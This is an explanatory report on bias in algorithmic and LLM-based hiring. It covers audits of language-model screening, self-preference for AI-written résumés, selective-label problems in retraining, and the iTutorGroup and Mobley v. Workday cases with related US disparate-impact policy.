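*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics models for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. About a quarter of black applicants' applications went to such positions. These rates and ratios cover only the 40% of applicants who stated their race.

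Each of these models should have passed pymetrics' check before release. That result may not last, because real applicants may differ from the test sample, vendors replace their models, applicants change how they write, and retraining changes the data behind the formula.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A vendor that builds on another company's language model has to switch to a new version when that company retires the old one. An experiment by Gao and colleagues gives an idea of how much the switch can matter. They tested fourteen language models that eight developers released between 2023 and April 2026.

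Gao and colleagues took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively black and the other distinctively white. After dropping incomplete records, they had 24,024 pairs for each model. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to call the candidate for a telephone interview. A second test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs, on thirteen of the models.

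The table shows seven of the models, grouped by developer with the older version first. A positive gap favours white candidates or men, and a negative one favours black candidates or women. Gaps are in percentage points, and "n.s." marks gaps that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Answered yes (race test) | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
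| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only one of the fourteen models in the race test to favour white candidates and the only one of the thirteen in the sex test to favour men. The later models showed either no clear race gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of black candidates. Ten of the twelve later models in the sex test favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that an earlier study by Rozado also found a preference for women in nearly all of the 22 models it tested on 70 professions.

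To judge whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the white name, and in 443 only to the black name. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

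(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so a value of 186 is almost certainly not due to chance. The four pairs for one advertisement are not fully independent, but the conclusion held when Gao and colleagues allowed for that.

GPT-5.4-mini had more split pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 871 favoured the white name and 904 the black one, so the same calculation gives a statistic of only 0.6. The average gap is close to zero, yet the two candidates got different answers in about one pair in fourteen, either because of the name or because the service's answers vary from run to run.

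A large test statistic also doesn't mean a large gap. GPT-3.5-turbo selected so many candidates that its impact ratio for black candidates was about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku selected only a quarter, so its sex gap of 5.80 percentage points gives men an impact ratio of roughly 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold.

If a vendor had audited its product on GPT-3.5-turbo and then moved to GPT-4o-mini, the audit would have found a bias towards white candidates and men, while the new version had a slight bias the other way on both race and gender. The share of candidates who got a yes would also have dropped from 91% to 48%, which can itself lower an impact ratio. An audit measures the output of one version. When the developer retrains the model on material the vendor never sees, the old results can't be used to predict which way the new ones will go. For that reason, the EU's AI Act will require a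 fresh assessment after a substantial modification.

Some of this audit's claims have weaker support than its gap figures. The reversal between generations rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against biased answers caused it, but they did not test that explanation. The prompt had little detail even for this kind of experiment. It gave the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, but no duties or requirements, and most of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured appeared only after they added an employer's own text. Oddly, GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the instruction was the same.

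Names were also the only signal of race, and a model can disadvantage a group without them. Staff at Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, removed names and locations from about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, then scored them (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, 2025). They counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median. For eight of the nine language models, the worst-off racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Eightfold had an interest in the result because it was comparing these models with its own product, which came out best. The candidates' qualifications may also have differed between groups.

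Its figures do include a change of version, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The usual measure of accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.77, so a vendor watching accuracy would have seen a small improvement. But the impact ratio fell from 0.997 to 0.873 for sex and from 0.774 to 0.718 for race. The drop for race could be chance, since some of the racial groups were small, but the drop for sex is harder to explain that way.

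Unlike an employer replacing a recruiter, a vendor replacing a model can run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare the results before it switches. Gao and colleagues' method needs little more than a fixed script. But the vendor has to know in advance that the developer is changing the model, and do the comparison while the old version still runs.

### When applicants write with AI

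A vendor that tested its hiring model on résumés from 2021 used text that people had mostly written themselves. Many applicants now write their résumés with a chatbot, which can affect their scores even if the model stays the same.

For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a careers site before chatbots were common. They had several language models rewrite the summary at the top of each one, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Then they showed a model two summaries of the same person, one by a human and one by the model itself, and asked which résumé was stronger.

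Most models preferred their own summaries to the human-written ones. After adjusting for measurable differences in the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the larger models. This is the probability of choosing the model's own text minus the probability of choosing the human's, so GPT-4o, at 82%, chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges had preferred the person's. One of the smallest models, LLaMA 3.2 1B, showed no preference.

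Some of this effect is probably a general preference for the way language models write, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name. When models compared their own summaries with another language model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

In a simulation, each model shortlisted four of ten résumés. Five had summaries written by humans, and five had the model's own summaries of the same people. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

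These experiments exaggerate what would happen in most real screening, because the model making the pairwise choices was given only two short summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setup, in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairings and nine of those models scored the letters out of ten. When the scoring model was given only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured model's lost 0.53. When it also had the CV, the largest average gain shrank to 0.12. With the CV included, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters, while DeepSeek V4 Flash still gave its own an extra 0.22 points.

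A small difference in scores can still determine who gets through. Pagan and colleagues divided the candidates for each job into 25 strong matches and 25 moderate ones, and gave the two groups letters from different models. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of which model had written their letter. The two lowest-ranked models were small ones that people can run free on a laptop. Their letters may simply have been worse, but an applicant's choice of free software is a poor predictor of job performance.

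An applicant who loses out only because they wrote their résumé without a chatbot has no discrimination claim, since writing unaided is not a protected characteristic. The hiring practice would become disparate impact discrimination if the people who write unaided, or with a weaker tool, came disproportionately from a protected group and the employer could not justify it.

Suppose a model passes 40% of applicants who polished their résumés with a chatbot and 25% of equally qualified applicants who didn't, a difference at the top of Xu and colleagues' range. If 80% of applicants under 40 use a chatbot and only 30% of older applicants do, the model passes 37% of the younger group and 29.5% of the older one. The impact ratio is 0.797, just under the four-fifths threshold. When the vendor tested the model, before anyone used chatbots, both groups passed at 25% and the ratio was 1.00. Xu and colleagues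 warn that unequal access to these tools could widen existing inequalities, but they did not measure who uses them, so an employer would have to check its own applicant pool to find out whether this disparate impact occurs.

If language models give lower scores to some styles of English, chatbots could also help applicants who use those styles by rewriting their applications in a style that scores higher. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to score interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom, with names and places removed. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every measure, partly because of features such as vocabulary and sentence length. Changing the names in them made no significant difference. However, the Indian speakers were all students aged 18 to 23, while the British group was older and spoke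 English as a first language, so the scores may partly reflect experience.

AI writing can also weaken an employer's defence. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, which found that written applications stopped being a useful sign of ability once AI made good ones easy to produce, and that clients hired the most able workers 19% less often. A 2021 study linking good cover letters to good work may therefore no longer show that screening on them is job-related.

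Xu and colleagues tried two fixes. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut LLaMA 3.3 70B's self-preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o cut its self-preference to 30%. That result is less impressive than it looks, because one small model's choices were almost unrelated to anything the researchers measured in the text. If both small models had voted at random, they would have outvoted GPT-4o a quarter of the time, which alone would have halved self-preference to 41%. An employer would need to know whether the panel still picked good candidates. Showing the model the full CV, as Pagan and colleagues did, looks like a safer first step.

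### When the model learns from its own decisions

Vendors and employers may retrain a hiring model on recent results to keep it up to date. But those results cover only the people the model let through, a problem researchers call selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 300 in each would do the job well. The model advances 200 from group A and 50 from group B, and the employer hires everyone it advances.

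| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 300 | 300 |
| Advanced | 200 | 50 |
| Advanced and did well | 140 | 35 |
| Rejected, but would have done well | 160 | 265 |

The employer learns how 250 people perform. In both groups 70% of them do well, so by that measure the model looks even-handed. No record contains the figures in the second and last rows of the table, which show that the model turned away 265 good applicants from group B. If the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can still see that it advanced 20% of one group and 5% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.25. But it can't see whether the rejections were mistakes. If it defends the ratio by claiming that group B had fewer good applicants, nothing in its performance data will contradict the claim.

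A fairness measure that uses performance data can therefore make a hiring model look fair when it isn't. One common measure compares the share of able applicants who advance in each group, which here is 47% in group A and 12% in group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this gap is always zero if an employer calculates it using only the people it accepted, because the share is then 100% in both groups.

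The methods employers and vendors use to fill in the missing results can also go wrong. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes one common method, which treats everyone who did not get an interview as someone the firm would not have hired. In the example, this method would record 140 good workers among group A's 1,000 applicants and 35 among group B's. The earlier rejections would then look like evidence that group A is four times as able as group B.

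Another method estimates how the rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the average error of the estimate for its rejected members, so the same average error distorts the result more for the group that the model rejects more often. Suppose the estimate gives every rejected applicant a 20% chance of doing well, which is right for group A but too low for group B. The employer would then count 35 + 0.20 × 950 = 225 able applicants in group B, when there were 300.

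Even if nothing is filled in, the next training set has only 50 rows for group B, where data is most needed, compared with 200 for group A. If the vendor used these rows to estimate how often each group succeeds, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for A and thirteen for B. Because a formula that fits group A well makes fewer errors overall, the training procedure is also less likely to pick up anything that predicts success only in group B.

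Retraining does not always make this worse. The 35 good workers from group B do enter the data, and if they outperform their scores, retraining may raise the scores of people like them. The worst case is when the model rejects everyone in a group. In a computer simulation from *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023), a model's initial data included no successful members of a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group in every round, despite being retrained.

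The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the fault. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good candidate above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the data it had collected, the faulty model scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that had started with representative data. On the whole population, the faulty model scored 0.660 and the other 0.756. In another simulation, a single change to the approval rule in the first round permanently excluded the group. A hiring manager who raises the cut-off for one busy season could in principle cause the same effect if the vendor retrains the model on that season's hires.

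### Interviewing applicants to learn about them

The direct remedy is to advance some applicants whom the model would have rejected and see how they do. Choosing them at random would work, but Chien and colleagues point out that this can harm the people chosen, for example if they are hired for a job they soon lose. Interviewing applicants is less risky than hiring them, and Li and colleagues studied a method that gives extra interviews to the applicants the firm would learn most from.

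They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters there interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the firm hired about a tenth of those. Li and colleagues built two models from the 2016 and 2017 records and applied them to the applicants who came later. Both estimated the chance that the firm would hire an applicant after an interview. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model ranked them by

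estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

where B is a bonus for being unlike the people in the training data. An applicant with an unusual degree or career gets a larger bonus, because the model has few similar cases and its estimate could be far out. As results come in for people like that, the bonus shrinks. Li and colleagues retrained both models after every 100 applicants.

| | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Women | Hired if interviewed |
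|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 38% | 27% |

Despite constant retraining, the standard model gave black and Hispanic applicants less than half the share of interviews that recruiters did, while the exploring model gave them more than double. Both models chose people whom the firm was much more likely to hire, though the exploring model's gain was about five percentage points smaller. This is good evidence that picking better candidates did not require interviewing so few black and Hispanic applicants.

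The hiring figures for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters weren't screening out weak applicants using information missing from the data. If they were, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than those chosen by lenient ones. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a fair comparison, and the two groups did equally well. The outcome measure is less reliable, because it records only whether the firm hired someone. If the firm's interviewers were biased, both models learned to choose the applicants those interviewers favored.

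Exploring also shifts the disadvantage to Asian applicants. Based on the shares in the table, their selection rate under the exploring model was about 0.4 times the rate for black and Hispanic applicants. By comparison, the selection rate for black and Hispanic applicants was about 0.6 times the rate for white applicants under the recruiters and 0.2 times under the standard model. These figures pool many vacancies, so they can't show what happened in any one, but an employer that adopted the method might have to defend it against claims from Asian applicants.

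The main version of each model used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which discrimination law generally forbids. Without those inputs, the exploring model still chose more black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, and it chose more Asian and fewer white applicants than the version that used them. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025), a mathematical study of hiring committees that favour people like themselves, found that picking from each group in turn, until the firm has learned enough about all of them, comes close to the best possible policy. The legal difficulty would be greater for that policy, because an employer could hardly follow it without choosing people by group.

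Li and colleagues used only old records, and their models could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed. A live trial would need an employer willing to interview applicants with lower estimated chances. A vendor can write the software for such a trial, but it depends on the employer to conduct the interviews and share the results.

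## iTutorGroup: an age rule exposed by one applicant, and the repair of past rejections

Researchers needed thousands of test résumés or millions of real applications to measure the gaps described so far. In 2020, one job applicant exposed an age rule in iTutorGroup's application software by submitting two applications. iTutorGroup was the brand name of three companies that taught English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2022), it hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year and had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

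### Two applications a day apart

According to the EEOC's complaint, as summarised by the trade publication HR Dive, iTutorGroup's software immediately rejected Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, when she applied online to be a tutor using her real date of birth. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

Pincus complained to the EEOC. After attempts to reach an agreement failed, the agency sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The agency alleged that the software had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

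iTutorGroup denied everything, and argued that its tutors were independent contractors whom the Act did not protect. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the rejected applicants later. They settled in August 2023, before they got to the applicants. No court ever examined the software, and even the cut-offs are slightly uncertain. The EEOC's press releases give them as "55 or older" and "60 or older", while the settlement describes the alleged rule as rejecting women over 55 and men over 60.

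### Why this rule was easy to find

The law firm Seyfarth points out that the EEOC's complaint alleged only a birth-date rule and did not mention AI or machine learning. Many news reports still called this an AI case, and the EEOC's own announcement tied it to the agency's new AI initiative. Someone at the company typed in the age limit, and nothing was learned from data. The case therefore did not involve a hiring model, and it is useful mainly as the simplest possible comparison with cases that do.

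Pincus's test worked because the rule was fixed, depended on one field and produced an instant result. A fixed rule treats every 56-year-old woman alike, so one pair of applications can expose it. She had changed only the date of birth, so that was the obvious explanation for the different result. The speed of the rejection made it unlikely that a recruiter had considered her application, and it let her reapply before much else could change.

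A learned score can lack all of these advantages. It can depend on age even without a birth date, because age can be inferred well enough from the year of a degree or the length of a career. To look twenty years younger, an applicant would have to change her graduation date and delete several jobs, so the two résumés would differ in experience as well as age. If the employer takes weeks to answer, it may have raised the cut-off or filled the job in the meantime.

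Suppose a model takes three points off older applicants' scores, and the cut-off is 70. The penalty changes the result only for people who would otherwise have scored at least 70 but less than 73. If they make up 6% of older applicants, the other 94% could repeat Pincus's test perfectly and get the same answer twice. For a 95% chance that at least one applicant sees a difference, 49 of them would have to try it:

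1 − 0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

Even then, the applicant who saw a difference could not be sure of the cause, because some language models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An investigator who could see the scores might find the three-point gap in the first pair. Kleinberg and colleagues claim this advantage for software, but applicants usually see only whether they got through.

### What the settlement required

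The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) made the settlement binding without any admission of wrongdoing. It bars iTutorGroup from screening tutors in the United States by age or sex, and from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. The companies may still ask whether an applicant is over 18.

iTutorGroup also had to pay $365,000 into a fund for people it had allegedly rejected because of age in March and April 2020. Split equally among 200 people, that would be $1,825 each before tax. The EEOC alone decided who got what, and applicants had to send it enough information to establish that they were eligible. Half of each payment counted as lost wages and half as damages.

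By then iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States and said it had no plans to resume, so the applicants got some money but may not get a second chance at the job. If it does resume, the decree requires it to email everyone it allegedly rejected because of age in those two months, invite them to apply again, and interview all who do. It must then report each result to the EEOC and explain in detail why anyone who reapplied did not get an offer. This part of the decree has "Hiring Preference" in its title, but it guarantees only an interview. These duties last until September 2028, or for three years after hiring resumes if that is later.

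A programmer could delete the age limit in minutes, but the applicants it had already rejected waited three and a half years for compensation. Correcting the software and compensating those applicants can conflict, because the birth dates that made the rule possible were also the simplest way to identify whom it had rejected. An employer that stops collecting ages and switches to a learned score can no longer calculate an impact ratio for older applicants, unless it asks for ages separately and keeps them from the people and software making the decision.

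### Repair when a learned score did the rejecting

Because iTutorGroup's rule was fixed and the company had applicants' ages, it could search for the people affected and get a short, exact list. A learned score may instead have lowered every older applicant's result by a few points, though most would have been rejected or advanced anyway. To find the applicants whose outcome changed, someone has to run a corrected model on the old applications and apply the cut-off used at the time. This requires the applications, the settings and preferably the old version of the model. Someone also has to choose the correction, and two corrected models that both close the gap between older and younger applicants may advance different people.

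An applicant whom the model wrongly rejected might not have been hired even after an interview. Suppose the corrected model would have advanced 40 more people to interviews, and the employer hired one in ten of those it interviewed. About four of the 40 would have been hired, but nobody can tell which four. If each lost job was worth $50,000 in wages, the total loss was $200,000. US courts have sometimes divided such a total among everyone who had a chance of being hired, which here would give each person $5,000. The four who would have been hired would get far less than they lost and the other 36 would get more, but the employer would pay roughly what the discrimination cost.

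The law gives applicants some help with the missing evidence. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a general pattern of discrimination, courts presume that each person the employer rejected under it was a victim. The employer must then show that it rejected that person for a lawful reason, which might be hard without stored scores.

The job a rejected applicant sought has usually been filled, and courts rarely order an employer to dismiss the person it hired, who did nothing wrong. They are more likely to give the rejected applicant priority for the next vacancy, sometimes with pay until one opens. iTutorGroup should have been an easy case, because it required only a bachelor's degree and hired tutors by the thousand. It could have hired all 200 rejected applicants without displacing anyone if it had not stopped hiring.

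### Deadlines and records

Compensation also depends on discovering the discrimination in time. The main US federal periods are short:

| Step | Period |
|---|---|
| Applicant files a charge with the EEOC | 180 days after the rejection, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law |
| Applicant sues after the EEOC sends a "right to sue" letter | 90 days |
| Private employer keeps applications and other hiring records | One year, or until the case ends if someone has filed a charge |

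If an audit finds a fault in a model that an employer has used for three years, the vendor can correct the model for future applicants. But most people whom the model rejected in the first two years will have missed the deadline to complain, and the employer may have lawfully deleted their applications. An applicant who receives a standard rejection message has little reason to file a charge within 300 days. Pincus had a reason, and her charge became the basis for a lawsuit on behalf of more than 200 people, most of whom probably didn't know why the company had rejected them.

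The one-year rule was also written before hiring models existed. It covers records that an employer makes or keeps, which may not include scores or old versions of a model stored on a vendor's computers. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

The federal Uniform Guidelines separately require employers to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity, but the EEOC plans to rescind that requirement. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, warns its clients not to treat the plan as permission to delete records. An employer that destroys records it should have kept for a lawsuit can face penalties in court and may lose the evidence that its selection method was job-related.

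### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The iTutorGroup lawsuit alleged disparate treatment, meaning that the software rejected people directly because of their age. The EEOC still pursues such claims. A learned score that harms older applicants through some neutral feature would fit a disparate-impact claim better, and the agency has largely stopped pursuing those.

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at ending the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order required the EEOC's chair to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate-impact liability, according to the National Law Review.

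In a September 2025 internal memo, the EEOC told its staff to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of that month, and to send the workers right-to-sue letters by the end of October. Bloomberg Law obtained a copy and reported on it in *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The law firm Benesch notes that charges that also alleged disparate treatment could continue. One worker sued the agency that October for dropping her case. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the EEOC has eliminated the posts of many of its statisticians and labour economists, whom it would need to analyse a hiring model's results.

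A worker who receives a right-to-sue letter can sue, but without an EEOC investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit, a power that rejected applicants don't have. The applicant has 90 days from receiving the letter to find a lawyer willing to start without those records.

The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would narrow the law. According to the Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the opinion treats unequal results as a tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination", and an employer could defend a practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose. A model that predicts performance even weakly might meet that standard.

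In July the OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes the EEOC's 2–1 vote in December to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Those reports counted employees, not applicants, so they never showed whom a model had rejected, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

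The government's main reason, according to The Washington Times (2026), is that fear of disparate-impact claims leads companies with neutral policies to hire and promote by race. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the administration also argues that these claims rest on the assumption that any racial imbalance comes from discrimination, and that they unduly burden businesses.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee among the EEOC's commissioners, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Epstein Becker Green, another employers' law firm, reports her objection and says the opinion is "not an obituary" for disparate-impact liability. Her objection is strong for hiring models. If a model learned by itself to subtract points for career breaks, an investigator may not find anyone who meant to disadvantage women.

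The government's worry also has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The city lacked strong evidence that the exam was unlawful, so discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. The Court did allow employers to consider effects on different groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it. An employer that redesigns its model for future applicants is therefore probably safer than one that reranks last month's applicants because of a racial gap. Reranking is much closer to what New Haven did, and the applicants who drop down the list may sue.

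State agencies and private plaintiffs, such as the applicants suing Workday, can still bring disparate-impact claims. Some places are also adding their own requirements, such as New York City's yearly bias audit. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep analysing their workforce data, but to do so through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the analysis. An employer that follows this advice may know its impact ratios, while the applicants suing it have to calculate them again from the underlying records.

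## Mobley v. Workday: what applicants, employers and the vendor can each prove

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a Californian vendor of personnel software, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Unlike Wendy Pincus, who could test her single rejection from iTutorGroup by giving a different date of birth, Mobley had no way of knowing which employers had used a hiring model, what score it gave him or whether anyone acted on the score.

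No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The parties have spent nearly four years arguing over whom applicants can sue, whether they can sue together and who has to hand over the records.

### A hundred rejections as evidence

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. She found that one man's experience could not establish a broad disparity, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The complaint also left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory".

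Mobley amended his complaint with more detail about the same rejections, and in July 2024 the judge let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises her reasons. Mobley said he was qualified for all of the jobs, which varied widely. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. He also alleged that Workday had trained its software on biased data. The judge dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose.

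At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible. As proof, a run of rejections is much weaker. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, as Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of 100 applications had that chance, the probability of getting no offer at all would be

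(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,700. But with a 2% chance per application, the probability of 100 failures is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. Jobs that attract a lot of applicants may well have odds like that, and people who get hired usually stop applying, so anyone with a hundred applications is likely to have faced poor odds for some reason. The reason could be a biased model, or a crowded field.

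The timing of rejection emails is ambiguous too. Workday told the court in March 2025 that a customer can set the software to reject all applicants unwilling to relocate, and to send the email immediately or later. Recruiters can also reject a group of applicants with one mass email. A rejection sent at two in the morning is good evidence of automation, but the automation may be a rule the employer set.

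### When a vendor is an employer's agent

US discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. He argued that the law covered it anyway, either as an employment agency or as an agent of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge rejected the first argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. She accepted the second because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of deciding whom to advance or reject, which they traditionally do themselves.

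Most business software does not make its vendor an agent in this sense. Judge Lin wrote that Workday's software was allegedly not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates over others. By that distinction, the relocation rule is rote because the software only applies a criterion the employer chose, while software that works out a grade from a résumé takes part in the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC, which has since retreated from disparate-impact cases, had supported Mobley.

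In June 2026 the judge went further under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that an agent could be liable only if the employer it acted for was liable. The judge disagreed, relying on the state Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. An agent is directly liable for its own actions, so the plaintiffs can win against Workday without first proving that each of several hundred employers broke the law.

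The judge also let applicants from other states bring claims under the California law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the software from its headquarters there. Workday had called this an overreach. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that at the hearing she found Workday's position "odd", since it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries.

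The same ruling narrowed the case. The judge struck out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it screens its own job applicants with the same software. The plaintiffs' lawyers had added both without permission. She kept a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Hughes alleges that a hiring model can infer illness from proxies such as employment gaps and medical leave. Workday objected only that she had raised this too late, so nobody has yet tested whether its software does this.

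The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin ruled that applicants can bring them too, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. If a higher court eventually sides with Workday, the federal age claim will fail however strong the statistical evidence is, though the California age claims might survive.

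### Three features and who switches them on

Workday sells employers a system for running recruitment from posting the job to the new hire's first day. The lawsuit now concerns three optional features of the system.

| Feature | Who built it | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Workday | A grade for how far the skills in an application match those in the job posting: strong, good, fair or low |
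| Spotlight | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 | A measure of how well an application fits the vacancy |
| Fetch | HiredScore | Past applicants who might suit an open job |

Each employer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it, and can also leave it on and ignore the results. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so an applicant who sees the Workday logo on a careers page cannot tell from it whether a model will grade the application.

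The list of challenged features changed during the case. The early filings discussed Candidate Skills Match and a "Workday Assessment Connector". The plaintiffs said the connector learned to imitate an employer's dislike of certain groups and used pymetrics, the game-based tests described earlier. Workday replied that the connector only links to other companies' tests and that it does not use pymetrics. In July 2025 the judge ruled that the case also included HiredScore's features, over Workday's objection that they were a separate product with different algorithms. HR Dive reported that by late August Workday was including all three features in its plans to list the employers concerned.

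Seyfarth fairly criticizes one of the court's opinions for mostly referring to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. Someone claiming disparate impact has to identify a particular practice, and these features could do harm in different ways. A low grade from Candidate Skills Match may put an applicant at the bottom of a list. Someone Fetch doesn't suggest is not rejected and gets no email, so they have no event to complain about.

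### One practice or thousands of decisions

Hardly any applicants would sue alone, because the statistical evidence would cost far more than one lost job is worth. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that they have enough in common to sue together.

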